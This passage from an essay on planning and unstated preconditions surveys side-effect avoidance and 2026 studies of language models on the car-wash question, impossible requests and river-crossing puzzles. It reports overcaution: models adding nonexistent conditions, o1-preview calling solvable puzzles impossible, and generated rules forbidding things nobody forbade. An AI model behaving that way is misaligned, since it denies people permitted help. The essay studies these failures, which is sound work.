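                  is true at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise
```

Dont-disturb and restore constraints both refer to the starting state, so the agent need not repair what others have broken. This also means that no set of these constraints can be contradictory, since an agent that changes nothing satisfies all of them. A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's command, so the agent should refuse an order it can carry out only by violating one. Restore constraints have lower priority than the command.

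Suppose a planner has the constraint that every file is on a backup tape or still exists, and it considers deleting paper.tex to free space. Before it adds the action, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and finds a violation if the file is not on tape. It then has four options. It can show that the effect was already true at the start, which fails here because the file exists. If the effect occurs only under some condition, it can make sure that the condition is false, but deletion is unconditional. It can make the other half of the constraint true by copying the file to tape. Or it can give up the action and look for another way to free the space. Each comparison takes little computation. Giving up an action leaves fewer ways to continue, which can speed up the search, but it can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or even to search forever.

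Weld and Etzioni assume complete and correct information, and they require every action description to list every change the action makes. So even if the fishermen gave the planner the constraint dont-disturb(whole(Net)), it would still approve the crossing, because the description of Row lists no effect on nets to check against the constraint. They close their paper by asking how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

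Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, treat incomplete models as inevitable. Designers describe in detail what matters for the agent's main task and leave out much of the rest, so the model doesn't contain the harmful effects, and people often discover them only after deployment. In one of the paper's two approaches, the agent learns a penalty for such effects from people's reactions or its own exploration, then avoids them as far as it can without doing its task too much worse. In the other, a person changes the environment, much as the fishermen might mark the net with buoys. Feedback can reveal an effect that nobody had listed, but someone usually has to see a torn net before the agent can learn to avoid nets.

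In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) propose that when nobody has specified which changes count as harm, a planner should judge a change by whether other agents can still do what they might want to do. Counting every change as harm would treat ringing a bell like burning a bridge. In one of their test problems, a robot truck driving to a factory leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter those cells afterwards. The planner should choose a route that cuts off as few animals as possible.

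They compute such plans by treating the harm as a cost and using an ordinary planner that minimizes total cost. At the river, suppose that rowing costs 1 and walking round by the bridge costs 3. A neighbor on the near bank may also want to cross, but he has a bad leg and can't walk to the bridge. If leaving him stranded by taking the only boat to the far side adds a penalty of 5, rowing alone costs 6, so walking is better. Rowing over and back before walking would avoid the penalty but cost more than just walking. Taking the neighbor along in the boat also avoids the penalty and costs only 1. The planner needs no explicit rule against stranding people, but it does have to be told that rowing moves the boat and that the neighbor needs one.

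The model's vocabulary is again the limit, and *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) treats it as a source of both worry and hope. People who did not write a model themselves are less likely to think of all the ways a plan might change the world, so they may state goals that leave out things they care about. But a model learned from data may describe the world in far more detail than a modeller would write for one task. For example, a modeller describing how to row across a river has little reason to mention fishing nets. If a learned model of the river includes nets and what boats do to them, a planner could notice before setting out that the crossing tears one, and ask the rower whether he minds.

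## 2022–2026: language models and the conditions nobody listed

The only way McCarthy knew to give a program the background knowledge of English speakers was to write it down, sentence by sentence. Language models are programs that can acquire such knowledge by training to predict the next words of a text. They are trained on a large share of what people have written, including a good deal about boats, oars and rowlocks.

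Having such knowledge, though, can mean being able to list the conditions when asked or noticing the one that applies while planning. A language model asked what can go wrong with a rowboat will usually name leaks, lost oars and broken rowlocks, and McCarthy's inventive dunce was excellent at naming conditions too. But a model asked only for a way across the river has to notice unprompted that one of these problems matters here.

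### Fifty meters to the car wash

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, in order to wash a car. All four recommended walking. STRIPS could not make this mistake if somebody had written the operator properly:

```
Wash(c)
  preconditions:  At(c, CarWash)
  add:            Clean(c)
```

The planner works backward from Clean(Car), finds that the car must be at the car wash, and looks for an action that moves cars. Walking doesn't qualify because it moves only the person. A language model can answer without anyone writing the operator, but nothing in the way it answers forces it to check preconditions.

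Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that only five of the models answered the question correctly every time over repeated trials. Opper also gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, with no further context, and 71.5 per cent said "drive". More than a quarter of the people therefore missed the condition too, which is slight evidence against McCarthy's picture of speakers who fill in such conditions without effort.

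Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested which additions to the prompt help. In 20 trials of the question alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving. It did so in 30 per cent of trials when Jo added facts about the user's car and where it was parked, and in 85 per cent when he instead told it to work through the situation, task, action and result before answering. Making the model state the goal first, which is also where STRIPS starts, helped more than supplying facts.

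The remedy is fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials when it received these instructions alone. When they were placed inside two longer prompts, of the kind companies use in their products, it was right in none of 20 trials with one and six of 20 with the other. Only two of those six correct answers mentioned that the car has to be there, while five other answers mentioned it but did not recommend driving. A program counted these by matching phrases, so a few may be misclassified.

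### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, studied the gap between the reason and the conclusion on a larger scale. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that nobody can carry out as stated. Someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, use a lighter 50 meters under water, prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. Prices, distances and schedules surround the impossible step and invite a calculation. An answer passes only if it points out the impossibility and offers no plan that ignores it. Here are four of the twelve models, in per cent of all requests:

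| Model | Points out the problem and declines | Mentions the problem but complies | Never mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 32.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 28.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 59.0 |

GLM-5.1 overlooks the problem about as often as Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in the test. But when Claude Opus 4.7 mentions the problem, it acts on it in about four out of five cases, while GLM-5.1 does so in fewer than two out of five. A model can therefore notice the problem and still produce the useless plan.

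Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it, because models could often state the relevant fact once the misleading task was removed. However, they probed the answers in which the model had mentioned the problem and complied anyway, so it is unsurprising that it could state the problem again. The result is weaker evidence about the 31 to 59 per cent of requests in which these four models, except GLM-5.1, never raised the problem. The scores also don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, as Wu and colleagues make clear, because they kept the requests that a strong model had got wrong.

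### Walking to buy a gift card

A more general objection to tests of this kind is that a model can do well by always being cautious if a hidden condition applies in every question. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two versions of each question. In one version, a person goes to the car wash to buy a gift card and should walk. Only a model that takes into account why the car matters will change its answer, rather than one that has merely learned that "drive" is the safe reply.

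They wrote 100 such pairs, in which the two versions differ by a small edit, such as replacing "couch" with "lamp" as the thing to be moved, and kept only pairs for which human raters agreed that the edit reverses the right choice. Selectivity is the rate at which a model chooses the cautious action when the condition applies, minus the rate when it is absent. It is 1 for a model that always switches correctly and 0 for one that ignores the condition, whichever action it favors.

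| | Cautious when the condition applies | Cautious when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never misses a condition and would come first in an ordinary test, but it reports nonexistent conditions in nearly a fifth of its answers. All ten models that Li and colleagues tested on these pairs add nonexistent conditions more often than they miss real ones. The human figure somewhat overstates people's accuracy, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs stayed in the set.

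Selectivity in effect measures whether a model reasons nonmonotonically in the right places. A program using the leaking-boat theory would score 1. Language models know far more conditions than that theory contains, but they are less reliable at changing their conclusions when they should.

The models still do worst on conditions like the one at the car wash, where the person has to bring some object. Across the ten models, the rate of cautious choices on these pairs is 73 per cent when the condition applies, compared with at least 92 per cent for every other type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models answer "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average.

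Li and colleagues also measured the probabilities that seven models with public weights gave to "walk" and "drive" as the distance varied from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. A model that treated the car's presence as a precondition would prefer driving at every distance, but the models' preference for walking faded with distance in the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop. The need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. Six of the seven recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right about the car wash mainly because its preference for walking is weak in general, even for a coffee shop 10 meters away.

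Like Bar-Hillel's objection about the taxi, these answers confuse which plan is better with which plan works at all. They treat leaving the car behind as a drawback to be weighed against the convenience of a short walk, as if driving would make sense only over a longer distance.

An obvious remedy is to tell a model to list the necessary conditions before it answers. On the paired questions, this hardly changed how often GPT-5.4 was right when the condition applied, but it made the model needlessly cautious in about five per cent more of the cases where the condition did not apply. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and model gave a reliable gain, which was small. A prompt that asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine the main resource missing made it behave as if the resource were missing nearly everywhere. Wu and colleagues report that simple prompts largely close the gap on SaliTrap, but every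 request in that benchmark contains an impossible step, so it cannot measure needless caution. Jo's test has the same limitation because it includes no question about the gift card.

### McCarthy's variants as a test

Adam Ishay and Joohyung Lee tested elaboration tolerance more directly, using McCarthy's own examples. In *LLM+AL* they gave several language models the missionaries and cannibals puzzle and sixteen of its variants, each described in English. GPT-4 solved three of the seventeen problems, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved none, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved seven. Ishay and Lee ran these tests in May and September 2024, and all four models are long superseded, so the errors are now more interesting than the scores.

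The models other than o1-preview mostly broke the rule that cannibals must not outnumber missionaries, and 35 of the 39 violations came within the first three crossings. When GPT-4 wrote search programs in Python, it tended to solve the original puzzle and ignore the elaboration, even though a program could have included the new fact, as Amarel's triples could not. For the variant in which a missionary can walk on water, the resulting plan was valid but took eleven crossings when seven are enough. For the variant with an oar on each bank, the plan was useless.

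o1-preview made the opposite mistake in five variants, among them the oars, and declared solvable puzzles impossible.

Ishay and Lee's own method has a language model write a logical theory and leaves the search to a solver:

```
English description
  →  vocabulary (objects, fluents, actions)
  →  background knowledge, as English sentences
  →  rules in BC+, a successor of Lee's C+
  →  solver runs the rules on test questions and on the puzzle
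  →  language model revises the rules; back to the solver
```

The second arrow is the one that matters for McCarthy's problem. One of the sentences the language model supplied, without anyone having to think of it, was "crossing a vessel causes the location of the vessel to change". This is the fact that was missing from McCarthy's own axioms for the puzzle.

With o1-preview as the language model, this method solved seven of the seventeen problems unaided. The other ten needed an average of 3.1 corrections by hand. Across these and thirteen other puzzles, 42 faults remained in the programs, and the largest group was twelve necessary rules that the model had not written. Five rules imposed conditions that nobody had stated. In the variant with only two rowers, for example, one rule forbade both of them to be in the boat together. Human corrections worked with this method, whereas GPT-4 on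 its own kept breaking the rules in the variant with the bridge, even after 50 rounds of correction.

Ishay and Lee wrongly list the puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three as unsolvable, and count it as a success that both o1-preview and their own method found no plan. Lee had shown in 2003 that five pairs can cross, so each score should be six. The solver must either have stopped its search too early or worked from a faulty rule. The formal semantics guarantees that the solver draws the right consequences from the rules, but not that the rules describe the puzzle correctly.

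Whether this counts as elaboration tolerance depends on which description of the problem one considers. The English description can be extended by adding a sentence, as English always could, but the formal theory is not extended, because the method writes a new program for each variant. This would be a good answer to McCarthy if the translation were reliable. Until it is, each new translation can introduce errors into parts that were correct before, a risk that McCarthy's method of leaving old sentences unchanged was meant to avoid.

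Later tests mostly change the size of the puzzle. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, reports that reasoning models mostly fail a river-crossing puzzle once it has three or more pairs. Critics pointed out that some of its larger puzzles have no solution, an objection that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) takes up. A reply added to the original paper says that the models fail well before those sizes, on a puzzle that takes only eleven moves, which is right as far as it goes. By 2026 the strongest models were doing better. According to *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), most models still frequently failed from the second to the sixth level of difficulty because they judged unsafe crossings inconsistently, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable. Increasing the number of people is the kind of elaboration that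 McCarthy ranked just above adding a sentence, so these results concern search more than elaboration tolerance.

It is harder to find out whether a model has understood a changed puzzle or remembers the old one. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) had three models write formal constraint programs for well-known problems in altered wording. All did worse than on the familiar descriptions, and the best two got eight of eleven right. DeepSeek-R1 could complete six of ten published programs from their beginnings, which suggests that it had seen them in training. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) moves altered classic puzzles to a new setting with the same logical structure, so that memory of the original can no longer mislead the model. But the procedure keeps a rewritten puzzle only if the model that wrote it also solves it. This raises scores in the new setting,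 at least for the models that did the rewriting, and so exaggerates the harm done by memory.

### A list of airports that nobody had closed

In all these cases, either the text left something out or the model relied on an old text instead of the new one. In a case from July 2026, a model goes wrong even though the text contains everything it needs. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses planning questions written in a formal language, with every object declared by type, so the closed-world assumption is justified.

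The model had to name an action that can never become possible in a problem about trucks, airplanes and packages. The airports are locations 10-0, 11-0 and 12-0. One correct answer is unloading a package from the airplane at 12-2, which is not an airport, so the airplane can never be there. The model answered that the airplane cannot fly from 11-0 to 10-0, but that flight was already possible.

It had correctly noted in its working file that a flight needs an airport at each end. But it took the list of airports from where the airplane stood at the start, and not from the declarations, so 10-0 dropped out:

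```
Stated:      10-0, 11-0 and 12-0 are airports
Used:        the airplane is at 11-0
Concluded:   10-0 is not an airport
```

This is a closed-world inference from an incomplete list. XII avoided this error by recording where its information was complete, but the language model had no such record. It wrote a reminder to check whether any other location could be an airport, then answered without checking, which is another case of raising a doubt without acting on it.

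A single failure proves little, but an experiment in the same paper points in the same direction. Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, which facts can ever become true in a given problem, and added lists of reachable facts to some of the questions:

```
No list            55.4% correct
Partial list       36.9%
Complete list      70.0%
```

A partial list of conditions led to worse results than no list, including for Gemma-4-12B, a model from another developer. A natural explanation is that the models wrongly assume the list is complete, which is the closed-world assumption Reiter described in 1977.

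The complete list came from a conventional planning program. When the model had to write its own program to produce the list, it did worse than when it reasoned in words, mostly because its program misdescribed the problem. In the 325 cases where the program was right, the final answer was always right too. Huang and colleagues tested only open-weight models of moderate size, so the largest commercial systems may do better. Their results still suggest an attractive division of labor, in which a symbolic planner produces the list and the language model supplies what the planner's model lacks.

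### Guesses that a planner can check

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, built a household robot on that division. Their system, HUME, keeps a symbolic model of rooms, objects and actions, and asks a language model to guess what is missing from it. Each guess becomes a hypothesis in a fixed form. Suppose that somebody has asked for an orange plate, and that the robot's model contains no plate at all. Two of the hypotheses, in simplified notation, are:

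```
h1   There is a plate in fridge 2.
     adds:       At(plate*, fridge2)
     depends on: nothing
     check when: the robot is at fridge 2 and the fridge is open

h2   The plate is orange.
     adds:       Orange(plate*)
     depends on: h1
     check when: the robot is holding the plate
```

The asterisk marks an object that may not exist. The entry "check when" gives the verification condition, the situation in which looking will show whether the object exists. HUME makes this condition the precondition of an extra action, "verify h2", so the planner can schedule the check like any other step.

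The robot then translates the instruction into a logical goal and lists the objects and predicates in the goal that its model lacks. The language model proposes hypotheses about them. A standard planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal if the hypotheses are true. Any action on an object whose hypothesis is unverified carries a heavy penalty, so the planner normally puts the check first. For the plate, the plan is to go to fridge 2, open it, verify h1, pick up the plate, verify h2, and deliver it. The planner assumes that every check will succeed. If the plate turns out to be blue, HUME records that h2 is false, requests other hypotheses from the language model, and plans again.

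A hypothesis of this kind comes with a test, which circumscription never provided. HUME marks each hypothesis as true, false or unknown, and the planner uses the penalty to decide when to check.

The robot can also form hypotheses about what an action does. In one trial it had to set a microwave to 40 seconds without knowing how much time the plus button adds. It guessed ten seconds, pressed the button, saw the display rise by five, and corrected its model before continuing. In another, it pressed a switch to turn off the living room light, went to look, and found the light still on, so it tried the next switch.

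Xiao and colleagues compared six planners to see which part of this approach matters. Two had no hypotheses, two treated the language model's guesses as facts, and two treated them as uncertain. In each pair, one used a symbolic planner and the other used a language model to plan. The language model was GPT-4.1 throughout. The tests covered a world of blocks and machines with unknown effects, eight tasks in five simulated houses, and five tasks for a physical robot in a home, with three trials of each. Planners without hypotheses consistently failed in the block world. Treating guesses as uncertain gave more successes and shorter routes than treating them as facts, with either kind of planner. The order was the same in the physical trials, though there were only fifteen runs per planner.

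HUME could also recover from the mistake at the car wash. Suppose the robot is told to get the car clean, but its model has no action that cleans cars. The language model might propose that paying at the car wash makes the car clean, omitting the condition that the car must be there. The robot would walk over, pay, and later find the car at home and still dirty. That refutes the hypothesis, and the next one may include the missing condition. The robot would waste a trip and the price of a wash, but nobody would have to explain the mistake to it.

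### What the instruction does not mention

HUME finds this gap because the word "clean" is in the instruction. Xiao and colleagues explicitly assume that the instruction contains the object concepts and predicates that the robot's model lacks. "Serve a heated chicken burger" mentions burgers, chicken and heat. But "row to the far bank" translates into At(Rower, FarBank), and every term in it is already in the model, so the robot finds nothing missing and has no reason to form a hypothesis about rowlocks.

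HUME can hypothesize an object, an attribute of an object, or a further effect of an action, each of which can help to reach the goal. It cannot hypothesize an additional precondition, which would only make the goal harder to reach. In McCarthy's river-crossing puzzle, it could conjecture a bridge but not a leak in the boat. Such hypotheses suit a robot that could not start without them, and they probably cover most of what a household robot doesn't know, but they don't address the qualification problem. HUME's language model could surely name a broken rowlock if prompted for possible obstacles, but HUME never prompts it for them.

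Xiao and colleagues also assume that the robot's basic skills work reliably and that the task is possible, which keeps such conditions hidden. HUME therefore stops only when it has used up its allotted attempts. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a later version might learn missing concepts from failed actions, as Fikes and colleagues had hoped to do with Shakey in 1972.

In the trials with the physical robot, the experimenters repeated a failed skill until it succeeded and put dropped objects back by hand, so that the results would reflect planning rather than clumsy execution. This is a fair way to compare planners, but an unlisted condition first appears as an action that fails for no reason the model can express, and the procedure removes such failures from the record as noise.
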